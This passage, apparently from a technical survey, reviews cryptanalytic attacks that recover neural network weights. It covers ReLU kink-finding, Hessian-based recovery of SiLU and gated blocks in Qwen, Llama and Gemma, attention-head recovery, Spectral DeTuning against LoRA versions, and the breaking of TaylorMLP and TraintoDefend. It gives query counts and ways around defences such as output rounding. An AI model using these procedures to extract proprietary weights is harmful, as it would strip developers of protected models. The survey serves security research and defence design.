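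Finding the direction of a unit's weights takes at least two bends in the boundary. In a network with three inputs, the unit's kink is a plane near each bend, and the boundary crosses it along a line. Many planes contain that line, but only one also contains a second, different line on the same kink. The weight direction is perpendicular to that plane. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, prove the corresponding result for first-layer units in networks with three or more inputs.

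Chen, Dong and colleagues published the first attack of this kind in 2024, but it took exponential time. In 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues presented one that they described as polynomial. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute that description, which assumes that an attacker can find kinks for every unit with a reasonable number of queries. In their trained networks, some units were almost always active, and observing one switch off became exponentially harder as depth increased. Such a unit still passes a signal to the next layer, so an attacker who leaves it out computes that layer's inputs incorrectly, whereas leaving out a unit that is always off causes no such error.

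Canales-Martínez and colleagues were less concerned about always-active units because they found none in their trained networks and expected the next layer's linear map to absorb any that occurred. Both observations can be correct, since the two papers studied different networks and different kinds of access. Ito and colleagues recover the missing weights from kinks in the next layer, which are easier to find. The copy then matches the original as long as the units in question don't switch.

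The 2025 attack also had a practical weakness, because for trained networks its sign step read the network's internal states, which a real attacker could not do. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito and colleagues, 2026) instead finds the sign from bends the attack has already collected. It compares the unit's weight direction, translated back to the network's input, with the direction of the boundary on each side of the bend. This similarity varies more from bend to bend on the active side, because the unit influences the boundary only on that side. With 50 bends per unit, the method found 506 of 510 signs in the second to fifth layers of a digit classifier with hidden layers of 128 units.

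Their complete attack, which used only labels, succeeded on much smaller networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. The copies chose the same label as the originals on over 98 percent of 100,000 inputs. Those inputs were Gaussian noise, so the figure doesn't directly measure agreement on real images.

Biswas and colleagues show that a test can easily overstate how well such an attack works. Their implementation used gradients, hidden activations and true weights, which a label-only attacker would not have. When they removed the true weights from the step that recovers the signs, that step became less accurate, but the finished copies still agreed closely with the originals.

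### When the architecture is unknown

Almost all of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the number and width of the layers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption for ReLU networks that return raw outputs. The attacker guesses that a layer has one unit, then two, and so on, and runs part of the weight recovery for each guess.

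If the attacker guesses too large a width, the extra units contribute nothing to the next layer, and their weights in that layer come out as zero. If the true width is 16 and the guess is 19, each recovered weight vector in the next layer ends in three zeros. The older sign test can show that the guess is too small. It changes a unit's input in two ways, and the output stays the same for exactly one of them if the width is correct but changes both times if the width is too small. The attacker recognises the last hidden layer because its units always affect the output with the same fixed weights. Shen and colleagues report complete recoveries of several networks, including some whose layers widen.

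### A defence based on similar weights

In TraintoDefend (2025), Kurian and Aysu added a penalty during training to make the weights of chosen pairs of units more alike. They expected similar units to switch at nearly the same point, so that a measured change in gradient would mix the weights of both units. Existing attacks failed to recover the protected networks within 48 hours.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, found a different reason for the failure. In six protected digit classifiers, none of the attack's small steps of up to about 3 · 10⁻⁵ made two first-layer units switch together. The attack failed later, when it grouped measurements by unit. With 784 inputs, the old rule assigned two measurements to the same unit if as few as ten coordinates agreed after scaling. Measurements from different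 but similar units passed this test, and one false match was enough to merge two groups.

Wu and colleagues instead fit one scale factor to all the coordinates and check that the biases agree under the same factor. This raised recovery of the first layer's weights, up to scale and sign, from 0 to 100 percent in all six networks, with relative errors of at most 2 · 10⁻⁷. They didn't recover whole networks, but the first layer was the one the defence protected. They call TraintoDefend the first dedicated defence, although *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) had proposed one five years earlier.

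Wu and colleagues also describe work by Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja on rounding a network's outputs. Rounding stopped the original attack, but a version that measured slopes over longer intervals still recovered the models.

### Obstacles to attacking language models

In slides about their 2020 attack, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov limit their claim to small, fully connected ReLU networks with a few layers, evaluated in 64-bit arithmetic with full-precision inputs and outputs. A language model behind an ordinary API meets none of these conditions.

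The kink search moves an input by tiny amounts along a line, but a language model's user can only choose tokens. With LLaMA's vocabulary, the embedding at each position is one of 32,000 fixed vectors, and no prompt can shift these vectors slightly. An interface that accepted embeddings directly would remove this obstacle.

Attention and normalisation would complicate the attack even in a model with ReLU feed-forward blocks. The kinks could still be visible, since Canales-Martínez and colleagues note that kinks remain visible after a softmax. But the output would be curved between kinks, so extending straight lines would no longer locate them exactly. The attention matrices also produce no kinks of their own, so the attacker couldn't recover them this way. Without them, the attacker couldn't compute the next block's input and continue layer by layer.

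Size is another obstacle. One feed-forward block of LLaMA-7B has about 135 million parameters, over 100 times as many as the whole CIFAR-10 network. Extracting the 784-128-1 network took about 30 queries per parameter. At that rate, extracting LLaMA-7B would take about 200 billion queries, even without accounting for the errors that accumulate over its 32 layers.

At low precision, rounding hides the effect of small steps. In the two-unit example, moving x by 10⁻⁵ near the first kink changes the output by at most 5 · 10⁻⁵, while neighbouring 16-bit numbers around 18 are about 0.016 apart. Longer steps help in small networks, but they are more likely to cross several kinks at once. In Wu and colleagues' protected network with 64 units per layer, steps of 10⁻³ made several first-layer units switch in about 3 percent of cases. A LLaMA-7B block has far more units, 11,008.

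Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov consider ReLU the only fundamental assumption of their method. Llama models use SiLU, which has no kink because its slope rises smoothly, from about −0.09 at an input of −2 to 1.09 at an input of 2. Later attacks on blocks that use SiLU measure this curvature instead.

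## Recovering feed-forward blocks with smooth and gated activations

SiLU and GELU bend smoothly over a short range of inputs, with no kink. A single unit a · SiLU(wx + b) has the second derivative a · w² · SiLU″(wx + b), and SiLU″(z) is 0.5 at z = 0, 0.05 at z = 2 and −0.03 at z = 4. An attacker can therefore learn about a unit's weights by measuring second derivatives at inputs near the unit's bend. The attacks on single blocks described here assume that the attacker can send any vector to the block and read its raw output.

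### Directions hidden in the curvature

When a block has many inputs, the second derivatives of an output form a matrix called the Hessian, with one entry for each pair of input coordinates. Take the older kind of block, f(x) = W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, and write w_j for row j of W₁, b_j for entry j of b₁, and v_j for column j of W₂. The attacker chooses a vector c and uses its entries to combine the block's outputs into a single number:

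c · f(x) = Σ_j (c · v_j) φ(w_j · x + b_j) + c · b₂

Each differentiation brings out one factor of w_j, and the constant at the end disappears. The Hessian is therefore

H = Σ_j (c · v_j) φ″(w_j · x + b_j) w_j w_jᵀ

Here w_j w_jᵀ is the matrix of all products of two coordinates of w_j, and each of its rows is a multiple of w_j. If the attacker changes c or x, the coefficients in the sum change but the matrices w_j w_jᵀ do not, so every Hessian is a weighted sum of the same matrices.

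A block with two inputs and two units shows why the attacker needs more than one mixture. Let the weight directions be (1, 2) and (1, −1). With coefficients 1 and 1, the Hessian H₁ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 5). The attacker cannot find the directions from H₁ alone, because a mixture of (2, 1) and (0, 1) with suitable coefficients gives the same matrix.

Suppose a second choice of c gives the coefficients 3 and 1, so that H₂ has the rows (4, 5) and (5, 13). The attacker looks for multiples of H₁ that leave a rank-one matrix when subtracted from H₂, and the only two are H₁ and 3H₁. H₂ − H₁ has the rows (2, 4) and (4, 8), which are multiples of (1, 2), and H₂ − 3H₁ has the rows (−2, 2) and (2, −2), which are multiples of (1, −1). The two mixtures together reveal both directions, though not their signs or lengths.

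This subtraction works only if a block has no more units than inputs, and transformer blocks usually have more. Hasan and Vassilev instead search for all the directions at once. They start from random unit vectors and adjust them, along with the coefficients for every mixture, until the sums match the measured Hessians as closely as possible. They repeat this from three random starts and keep the best match.

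### Queries and mixtures

The attacker estimates second derivatives from outputs at nearby points. For one input coordinate i and a small step h, the estimate is

(f(x + h·e_i) − 2f(x) + f(x − h·e_i)) / h²

where e_i is the vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. A pair of different coordinates takes four queries, one for each combination of a step up or down. For d input coordinates, the total is 1 + 2d + 4 · d(d − 1)/2 = 2d² + 1 queries. At a width of 64 that is 8,193, and at 4,096 it is 33,554,433.

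Every query returns the block's whole output vector, so the attacker can compute as many mixtures as needed from the same queries by changing c. The number of independent mixtures from one point x can't exceed the number of outputs, and a unit far from its bend at x contributes little to any of them. Measuring at a second point can reveal such units, but takes another 2d² + 1 queries.

Hasan and Vassilev tested blocks with 64 inputs and 128 units. Each mixture has 2,080 distinct entries. Each of the 128 directions has 63 unknowns once its length is fixed, plus one coefficient per mixture. Four mixtures give 8,320 measurements for 8,576 unknowns, so the attacker needs at least five mixtures. The table shows the average alignment between recovered and true directions in one model per activation, where 1 means a perfect match up to sign.

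| Mixtures | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.529 | 0.523 |
| 8 | 0.843 | 0.754 |
| 16 | 0.920 | 0.943 |
| 32 | 0.933 | 0.963 |

With four mixtures, the search could match the measured Hessians closely and still return the wrong directions. A good fit therefore does not prove that the directions are correct, and a real attacker sees only the fit.

Eight mixtures should be enough in principle, because in all six models that Hasan and Vassilev checked, any small change to the directions and coefficients altered at least one of the eight Hessians. But small measurement errors could still cause large errors in the directions. This sensitivity fell by a factor of about 3.4 for GELU and 4.3 for SiLU when the number of mixtures rose from eight to sixteen, which helps explain the jump in alignment. Hasan and Vassilev also link SiLU's greater sensitivity to lower recovery, which fits the results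 for eight mixtures but not for sixteen or more, where SiLU did better.

### Tests on small vision transformers

Hasan and Vassilev tested the attack on image classifiers rather than language models. They trained three vision transformers with GELU and three with SiLU on CIFAR-10. Each had four layers and a width of 64, and classified about 78 to 80 percent of the test images correctly. The attack targeted the last layer's feed-forward block and used 8,193 queries and sixteen mixtures.

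The average alignment was 0.919 for GELU and 0.940 for SiLU, with 86.7 percent of directions scoring at least 0.90 for GELU and 91.1 percent for SiLU. An alignment of 0.92 corresponds to an angle of about 23 degrees, so these weights were recovered much less precisely than in the best attacks on ReLU networks, which found weights to within 10⁻⁹ or better. Most of the error comes from the search rather than from estimating the Hessians, since using exact Hessians computed from the true weights in one GELU model raised the alignment only from 0.920 to 0.934.

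To build a working copy of the block, Hasan and Vassilev kept the recovered directions fixed and fitted the length and sign of each row of W₁, the biases, and W₂. This took another 12,000 queries, using hidden states from real images as inputs. With the copy in place of the original block, the classifier gave the same label as before for 92.8 percent of the test images with GELU and 95.0 percent with SiLU. Its accuracy fell by 1.24 and 0.57 percentage points, respectively.

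These figures are weaker evidence about the recovered directions than they may seem, because the other three feed-forward blocks and all the attention weights were still the originals, and the residual connection carries information past the replaced block. Hasan and Vassilev don't report how well a copy fitted around random directions performs, so it is unclear how much of the agreement depends on the attack.

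They expect the same mathematics to apply to language models with ungated blocks, but they did not test one. At a width of 4,096, with the traditional four times as many hidden units, the search would have to find about 67 million numbers for the directions, compared with 8,192 in these tests.

### Rounding, noise and the size of the step

Hasan and Vassilev tested two defences on one GELU model. One rounded every output to four decimal places, and the other added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001. With the original step of 0.01, either defence lowered the alignment to about 0.33, and no direction scored above 0.90.

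The attack failed because the estimate divides by h². Rounding to four places changes each output by at most 0.00005, so the three readings in the formula above can add up to an error of 0.0002. Dividing by 0.01² turns this into an error of up to 2. If the attacker increases the step to 0.3, the same rounding causes an error of only about 0.002. A longer step also adds error because the curvature changes along the way, but for these blocks that error was small. With the longer step, the alignment recovered to 0.919 with rounding and 0.908 with noise.

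An attacker can try several steps, at 8,193 queries each, and keep the one that gives the best fit. A defence tested against only one step can therefore look much stronger than it is. However, rounding to four decimal places is still fairly fine, and the number formats language models usually run in are often coarser.

### Whole networks with other activations

Another approach relies on smooth activations being nearly linear except around their bends. SiLU(10) is 9.9995 and SiLU(−10) is −0.0005, so SiLU nearly equals ReLU far from zero. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) compares neighbouring regions where a network is almost linear, and uses higher derivatives where it is not. The paper reports recovering both weights and biases for a broad class of activations that includes GELU, SiLU, SELU and sigmoid.

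For several of these activations, they recovered a unit's weight direction more easily than for ReLU. They also show how to identify the activation function when the attacker doesn't know it, so a provider gains little by keeping it secret. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions* (Qi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) covers other activations, including PReLU, ELU and step functions, and also considers services that return only labels.

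The sign of a unit remains difficult with smooth activations. For both SiLU and GELU,

φ(z) − φ(−z) = z

so reversing a unit's weights and bias changes its output only by a linear term, which has no curvature. Asselineau and colleagues analyse the resulting ambiguity in networks that apply one activation after each linear layer. Shi and Fu use the same identity to find the signs in gated blocks, which don't have that structure.

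### Separating the two branches of a gated block

For one hidden unit of a gated block, write w for its row of W_gate, u for its row of W_up and v for its column of W_down. The unit contributes

v · SiLU(w · x) · (u · x)

Its Hessian, for an output where v has the entry 1, is

SiLU″(w · x)(u · x) · w wᵀ + SiLU′(w · x) · (w uᵀ + u wᵀ)

The first term contains only the gate direction, as in an ungated block. The second term mixes the gate with the other branch, so the attacker cannot treat the Hessian as a sum of matrices of the form w wᵀ. Hasan and Vassilev left this case to future work. Shi and Fu's attack handles it in several stages, for blocks without biases.

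The attack first looks for gate directions. Each of the block's m hidden units contributes at most two matrices to its Hessians, one of each kind, so all the Hessians lie in a space of at most 2m dimensions. Shi and Fu estimate this space from measurements and search it for matrices of the form q qᵀ. The mixed term doesn't have this form unless w and u point along the same line. Each time they find a match, they remove it and search again, until they have m different directions. Other matrices in the space could have this form by coincidence, so they treat the directions they find as candidates.

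For the next stages, the attacker queries both x and −x. Since sigmoid(z) = ½ + ½ tanh(z/2), SiLU splits into two parts:

SiLU(z) = z/2 + (z/2) · tanh(z/2)

The first part is odd, meaning that it changes sign when z does. The second is even, because z and the tanh both change sign and the changes cancel. In the block, each part is multiplied by u · x, which also changes sign with x, so odd becomes even and even becomes odd. Half the sum of the two responses and half their difference are therefore

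E(x) = ½(f(x) + f(−x)) = ½ Σ (w · x)(u · x) v

O(x) = ½(f(x) − f(−x)) = ½ Σ (w · x) tanh(w · x / 2)(u · x) v

Suppose a block has a single unit with w · x = 2, u · x = 3 and v = 1. It returns 5.285 for x and 0.715 for −x, so E is 3 and O is 2.285. If w pointed the opposite way, the block would return −0.715 and −5.285, so E would be −3 but O would still be 2.285. An attacker can therefore work with O without knowing any of the signs, and use E to find them later.

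The attacker finds the length of w by comparing short and long inputs. For short inputs, tanh(z/2) is close to z/2, so the unit's contribution to O is about ¼(w · x)²(u · x)v, which grows with the square of w's length. For long inputs, the tanh is close to 1 or −1, so the contribution is about ½|w · x|(u · x)v, which grows in proportion to w's length. The attacker already knows the direction of w from the first stage, so the ratio of the two measurements gives its length. The attacker can then calculate the product of u and v.

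Only the sign of each unit is still unknown, and it appears in E as a factor of 1 or −1. The attacker can find all the signs together by solving a linear least-squares problem and rounding each answer to 1 or −1, whichever is nearer. A Qwen block with 3,072 units takes one such calculation, whereas the early attacks on ReLU networks tried every combination of signs.

Shi and Fu then return to the saved Hessians and adjust the gate directions to fit them better. The last stage rounds the weights to the model's storage format. Because of the scaling symmetry between u and v, the earlier stages do not determine their relative size, so the procedure first tries 513 scales for each unit and keeps the one at which rounding changes the weights least.

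The method also works with GELU. E stays the same, and O contains a slightly different function in place of the tanh.

### Results on Qwen, Llama and Gemma

Shi and Fu applied the attack to blocks from three language models. They ran the blocks in 64-bit arithmetic, although the published weights use BF16, a 16-bit format. Most of the tests covered only part of a block. An attacker who sets some input coordinates to zero learns nothing about the matching columns of W_gate and W_up, and one who ignores some outputs learns nothing about the matching rows of W_down.

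| Target | Hidden units | Inputs covered | Outputs covered | Share of the block's weights | Median output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, six layers, first step | 3,072 | 192 of 1,024 | 128 of 1,024 | 17% | 0.08% to 0.14% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, six layers, extended | 3,072 | all 1,024 | 128 of 1,024 | 71% | 4 · 10⁻⁸ to 9 · 10⁻⁶ |
| Llama-3.2-1B, one layer | 8,192 | 256 of 2,048 | 128 of 2,048 | 10% | 0.20% |
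| Gemma-3-1B, one layer | 6,912 | all 1,152 | all 1,152 | 100% | 0.49% |

The output error is the length of the difference between the copy's output and the true output, divided by the length of the true output. Shi and Fu measured it on random Gaussian inputs, not on hidden states from text. They ran each test once.

Only the Gemma test covered a complete block, and it had the largest median error. One in a hundred of its responses was off by at least 1.8 percent, and the worst was off by 5.6 percent. Memory limited how many outputs the Qwen tests covered. Each query returns all 1,024 outputs, but storing their full Hessians would take about 256 GiB, compared with 32 GiB for 128 outputs.

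In the Qwen test, the first step used 9.9 million queries, mostly to compute Hessians at 64 random points, which takes 4 · 192² queries per point. Full Hessians for all 1,024 inputs would have taken 268 million queries. Shi and Fu instead kept the recovered columns fixed, added at most 192 inputs at a time, and measured the curvature only along selected directions. They then adjusted all the weights to fit fresh responses. The complete procedure took 28.5 million queries in three of the layers. Running 9.9 to 28.5 million queries one after another, at 10 to 100 milliseconds each, would take between 27 hours and 33 days.

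The first search returned too few directions for three of the six Qwen layers, and the results for one of those three also included a duplicate. The attacker can detect both problems without seeing the true weights and fix them using saved measurements. One layer had to be handled separately when its error stopped falling, and it ended with the largest error of the six.

In the Llama test, extending the recovery from 256 to 512 inputs failed at first because the new fit changed columns already recovered. A separate calculation that held those columns fixed reached an error of about 0.1 percent. The 9.4 million recovered weights made up about 19 percent of the block's total. After rounding, 81.1 percent of them matched the stored values exactly.

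### Arithmetic precision as an obstacle

The results are much worse when the block itself runs at low precision. Shi and Fu ran the first layer of Qwen3-0.6B in BF16 using vLLM, a common program for serving language models. The median output error was 4.6 percent, and only 2.19 percent of the 2.75 million recovered weights matched exactly. Another 8.1 percent were within two rounding steps.

In 64-bit arithmetic, the extended recovery reached an error of 7.5 · 10⁻⁸ on the same layer. Comparing the BF16 error with this figure overstates the effect of precision, because the BF16 test stopped after the first step and covered 192 inputs. The closest 64-bit result, also for 192 inputs, had an error of 0.08 percent, so the BF16 error was about 56 times as large at a similar stage of the attack. This comparison isn't perfectly controlled either, because the BF16 test used 512 outputs instead of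 128 and a slightly different procedure.

BF16 is too coarse for the step size used to measure curvature in the 64-bit tests, h = 0.003. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.0078 apart, so rounding can change each output by up to 0.0039. The formula for a pair of coordinates combines four outputs and divides by 4h², so with h = 0.003, rounding alone could cause an error of more than 400. With h = 5, the error would be at most 0.00016, but the input would move so far that the curvature would change considerably along the way.

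In a separate test, Shi and Fu kept the computation in 64-bit arithmetic and rounded only the returned vector. For FP32, the usual 32-bit format, they used steps of 0.3 and the median error was 0.8 percent. For FP16 they used steps of 5 and 10 together, and the median error was 1.9 percent. For BF16 they used steps of 5, and the median error was 8.0 percent. To get a result with BF16, they had to accept much weaker candidates for gate directions, and they still found only 2,975 of the 3,072 they needed.

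Median scores can hide units that the attack missed completely. In the BF16 test on Qwen, the median alignment of the gate directions was above 0.9999, but the lowest was 0.05, meaning that the recovered direction was nearly perpendicular to the true one. Counting the directions would not have revealed this error, because the attacker had found the expected number. Shi and Fu found similar failures in two small Llama-style models, one run in FP16 and one in TF32, a reduced-precision format for matrix multiplication. Only a T5 block run in FP32 had no badly wrong direction, and its median output error was 0.3 percent.

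More queries might improve the BF16 result, since Shi and Fu did not increase the query budget to look for exact weights. Their figures show what one attack achieved with about 9.9 million queries and don't set a lower limit on the error.

### Attention weights

To recover a whole transformer layer, an attacker would also need its attention weights. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, show how to recover these for a single attention head that returns one number, when the attacker can send any sequence of vectors. They combine the query and key matrices into one matrix W, and the value and output weights into one vector v.

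With only one vector in the sequence, attention gives it a weight of 1, so the responses reveal v. With two vectors, softmax becomes a sigmoid, which the attacker can invert. In one dimension, suppose W = 0.5 and v = 2. A sequence containing only 1 returns 2. The sequence 3, 1 returns 4.924, an average of 6 and 2 with a weight of 0.731 on the 6. Since 0.731 is the sigmoid of 1, the two attention scores differ by 1. That difference is (3 − 1) · W · 1, so W is 0.5. For vectors with d coordinates, d + d² such queries recover all the parameters.

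Real models use several heads and add their results, and this sum can hide the individual heads. If two heads have the same W, every input gives them the same attention weights, and only the sum of their v vectors affects the output. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, merge such heads and recover the rest. They send one altered vector followed by m copies of another vector, and subtract the response to a single copy. Each head then contributes

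c · r / (m + r)

where r depends on its W and c on its v. In the example above, c is 4 and r is 2.718, so m = 1 gives 2.924, the difference between 4.924 and 2. With H heads, the responses for 2H values of m determine every r and c. The attacker doesn't know which values belong to the same head in different queries, but scores add when input vectors add, and only values from the same head fit these sums. The whole recovery takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries.

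The attack succeeded every time in calculations with 180 digits. With a width of 128 and eight heads, it used 524,273 queries to recover 132,096 parameters with errors below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. When Kim and Kim rounded only the responses to ordinary 64-bit numbers, the attack still succeeded in 99 of 100 runs with a width of three and two heads, but only once with four heads and never with eight. The heads had random Gaussian weights, so it is also unclear how the attack would perform on trained heads.

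The method also assumes that all copies of a vector get the same attention score. Llama models adjust each query and key according to its position, so identical vectors at different positions would generally get different scores.

Attention weights are also hard to recover for attackers with a different kind of access. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) considers private-inference systems that hide the multiplications inside attention. The attacker can write linear equations for the combined query and key matrix, but recovering it remained a challenge because the number of unknowns for each head is the square of the width, or 16.8 million at a width of 4,096.

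### From a block to a complete model

An attacker with ordinary API access would have to supply chosen inputs to a block and calculate its responses from the model's final outputs. No published method does this for a complete language model, and Shi and Fu call it the main open step towards an end-to-end attack.

The curvature formulas need input vectors that differ by a fixed amount in one or two coordinates, and the gated attack also needs pairs of exactly opposite vectors. No known method finds prompts that produce such hidden states deep inside a model. The gated attack finds the lengths of the gate rows by comparing very short and very long input vectors, which RMSNorm would prevent. An interface that accepted hidden states before normalisation wouldn't fully solve the problem, because normalisation is non-linear and adds its own curvature. Hasan and Vassilev avoided this by feeding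 vectors directly to the block, past the normalisation step.

On the output side, every later layer changes the block's response before it reaches the attacker. Even for the last block, the attacker can't observe the output directly. An attacker can recover the final hidden state from the logits up to an unknown linear transformation, but that state is the normalised sum of the block's input and output. The attacker doesn't know the input, and normalisation has removed the length of the sum.

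Kim and Kim come closer to a combined attack, but in a much simpler setting: a one-layer transformer with ReLU and no biases, normalisation or residual connections. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, subtracting the response to −X from the response to X cancels the non-linear part of the feed-forward block and leaves only attention. They prove that, under further conditions and with exact arithmetic, the attacker can then construct an equivalent transformer. The same subtraction wouldn't isolate attention in a model with SwiGLU, because the odd part of a gated block still contains the tanh.

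Shi and Fu suggest that any service that lets customers query a single block should restrict access, limit the number of queries, return fewer digits, and look for pairs of opposite inputs or many inputs that differ by small steps. They did not test these measures. Their results with rounded outputs suggest that returning fewer digits would make a copy less accurate but would not prevent copying.

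## Recovering original weights from altered published copies

An attacker can study altered copies of secret weights without querying the model. Developers release such copies when they publish several fine-tuned versions of a private base model, publish a model in a format designed to hide its weights, or install a disguised model on customers' devices. In the last case, the attacker can usually also download the public model that the secret one was made from.

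### Several fine-tuned versions of one base model

Developers often train a base model, fine-tune it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and publish only the fine-tuned version. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed that several such versions together can reveal the base model's weights. Their attack, Spectral DeTuning, works on versions made with LoRA, where the low-rank matrix added to a weight matrix W is a product BA. The developer publishes only the sum, so an attacker with n versions sees

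Wᵢ′ = W + BᵢAᵢ, for i = 1 to n

The attacker looks for one shared matrix and n matrices of rank at most r such that adding the shared matrix to each of the others comes as close as possible to the published matrices. Either part is easy to compute once the other is known, so the attack alternates between them. It first estimates W as the average of the published matrices. It then subtracts this estimate from each published matrix and keeps only the r largest singular values of the result to estimate BᵢAᵢ. Next, it subtracts these low-rank estimates from the published matrices, averages what remains to get a better estimate of W, and repeats both steps.

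Suppose W is a 3 × 3 matrix with 5, 6 and 7 on its diagonal, and each of three published versions adds 3 to a different diagonal entry, which is a rank-one change. The other entries stay the same, so we can track only the diagonals, which are (8, 6, 7), (5, 9, 7) and (5, 6, 10). Their average is (6, 7, 8). Subtracting it from the first version leaves (2, −1, −1), whose best rank-one approximation is (2, 0, 0). Subtracting that approximation from the first version gives (6, 6, 7). The same steps turn the other two versions into (5, 7, 7) and (5, 6, 8), and the new average is (5.33, 6.33, 7.33). The next round gives (5.11, 6.11, 7.11), and each further round divides the error by three. Real LoRA updates usually change every entry of a matrix, so an attacker couldn't spot them by eye, but the singular value decomposition separates them in the same way.

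Two versions would not be enough in this example, because the diagonal (8, 9, 7) differs from each of the first two in a single entry, just as the true diagonal (5, 6, 7) does. The third version rules out (8, 9, 7).

The attacker also needs to know the rank r of the update. Subtracting one version from another cancels the original weights W and leaves a matrix whose rank is at most the sum of the two updates' ranks. By comparing many pairs, Horwitz and colleagues found the correct ranks in every one of the hundreds of combinations they tried. The same subtraction also identifies a version made from a different base model, because the difference then has full rank.

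For their language-model test, Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B 15 times on example conversations, using a different random 80 percent of the data each time. They then made 15 more versions with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons between answers. The updates had rank 64 and changed the four attention matrices in each of the 32 layers. Horwitz and colleagues report the logarithm of each matrix's mean squared error, averaged across matrices. The table converts this average to a typical RMS error.

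| Fine-tuning | Versions used | Error of one version | Error of the average | Error after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example conversations | 12 | 5 · 10⁻⁵ | 2 · 10⁻⁵ | 6 · 10⁻⁹ |
| DPO | 8 | 1 · 10⁻⁵ | 4 · 10⁻⁶ | 9 · 10⁻¹² |

Averaging logarithms reduces the influence of the few matrices that fail to converge, so these figures describe a typical matrix, not the worst one. The recovery took under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards. Two image models needed only five versions each, and for one of them the researchers used LoRA updates that other people had posted online. An attacker can also judge the result without knowing W, by measuring the error between the fitted sums and the published matrices. In the tests with those online updates, this error had a correlation of 0.994 with the true error.

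The Mistral versions must have been stored at fairly high precision. Rounding a weight of 0.02 to BF16 can change it by up to 0.00006, about as much as the fine-tuning did, and rounding errors do not form a low-rank matrix, so versions published in BF16 would be harder to attack than the table suggests. But if the base model's own weights were in BF16, an attacker with errors as small as these could round the recovered weights to BF16 and get nearly all of the stored values exactly.

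The method fails when full fine-tuning changes a matrix in all directions. The difference matrices can then have any rank, so every choice of W fits the published versions perfectly. The attack also becomes less accurate as the rank grows. On a small vision transformer, raising the rank from 8 to 32 increased the typical error from about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ in one set of runs and to 4 · 10⁻³ in another. The latter is about as large as the error from using a fine-tuned version unchanged. Horwitz and colleagues leave full fine-tuning to future work, so it is unclear whether some fully fine-tuned models change in few enough directions to be vulnerable.

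"Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models" (2024) identified no developer that had published several LoRA-aligned versions of one foundation model, so its Mistral test used a base model that was already public. It also identified no defence, but suggested changing the training so that an attacker would need an impractical number of versions. Developers who have already published several versions can't take them back. A developer who publishes only one is safe from this attack, because a single set of altered weights can be split into original weights and changes in endless ways.

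### Publishing a Taylor series in place of the weights

TaylorMLP, a scheme from 2024, is meant to let people run a model on their own computers without learning its weights. It applies to the feed-forward blocks. In an ungated block W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, the developer publishes W₁ but hides W₂ and both biases. For each weight w in W₂, attached to a hidden unit with bias b, the developer publishes the coefficients

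θₙ = w · φ⁽ⁿ⁾(z₀ + b) / n!

Here φ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the n-th derivative of the activation function, and z₀ is a published number near the middle of the unit's usual input range. The θₙ are the coefficients of a Taylor series, which approximates a smooth function near one point by a polynomial. A user with input z sums θₙ(z − z₀)ⁿ over n to get approximately w · φ(z + b), the unit's contribution to the output.

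According to Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, the scheme's designers claimed that the published model could not feasibly be fine-tuned and would run up to eight times more slowly than the original, discouraging abuse and giving paying customers a better product. The scheme was secure only if nobody could separate w from b, but the designers did not prove that this was hard.

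Yang and colleagues separated them with a division. All the coefficients for one weight contain the same factor w, so it cancels when the attacker divides one by another:

2θ₂ / θ₁ = φ″(z₀ + b) / φ′(z₀ + b)

Only b is unknown on the right-hand side. Suppose a block uses SiLU and the published coefficients for some weight w are θ₁ = 0.520 and θ₂ = 0.441. Then 2θ₂/θ₁ is 1.70, and the ratio of SiLU's second derivative to its first has that value only at −0.5, so b is −0.5. The slope of SiLU at that point is 0.260, so w is 0.520/0.260 = 2. Other ratios can occur at more than one point, in which case the attacker compares further coefficients.

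They count a weight as recovered if its relative error is below 1 percent. The table covers only the weights that TaylorMLP hides.

| Model | Hidden weights | Share recovered | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 28 million | 99.99% | 20 s | $0.01 |
| OPT-1.3B | 403 million | 99.76% | 117 s | $0.05 |
| OPT-2.7B | 839 million | 99.82% | 188 s | $0.07 |
| OPT-6.7B | 2.1 billion | 99.88% | 418 s | $0.17 |
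| Llama-2-7B | 1.4 billion | 100.00% | 319 s | $0.13 |
| Llama-2-13B | 2.8 billion | 100.00% | 571 s | $0.22 |

The attack ran on an ordinary 20-core computer with no graphics processor, and the costs are estimates based on cloud prices. The failures occurred because the ratio becomes numerically unstable for some inputs far from zero. Llama-2-7B has as many hidden weights as one 4,096 × 11,008 matrix per layer, or about a fifth of the model. The 1 percent criterion is looser than recovering the exact stored values, because neighbouring BF16 numbers differ by only 0.4 to 0.8 percent. Yang and colleagues scored only the weights and did not test a model rebuilt from them.

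An attacker who recovers the weights can also remove the slowdown by putting them back into an ordinary block. Yang and colleagues therefore treat resistance to weight recovery as a weak requirement and define two stronger ones: an attacker should be unable to run the published model with less computation than intended, or to tell which of two sets of original weights it came from. They do not offer a repaired version of TaylorMLP, but they advise future designers to state exactly what an attacker can do, base a security proof on a problem accepted as hard, and attack their own scheme before release.

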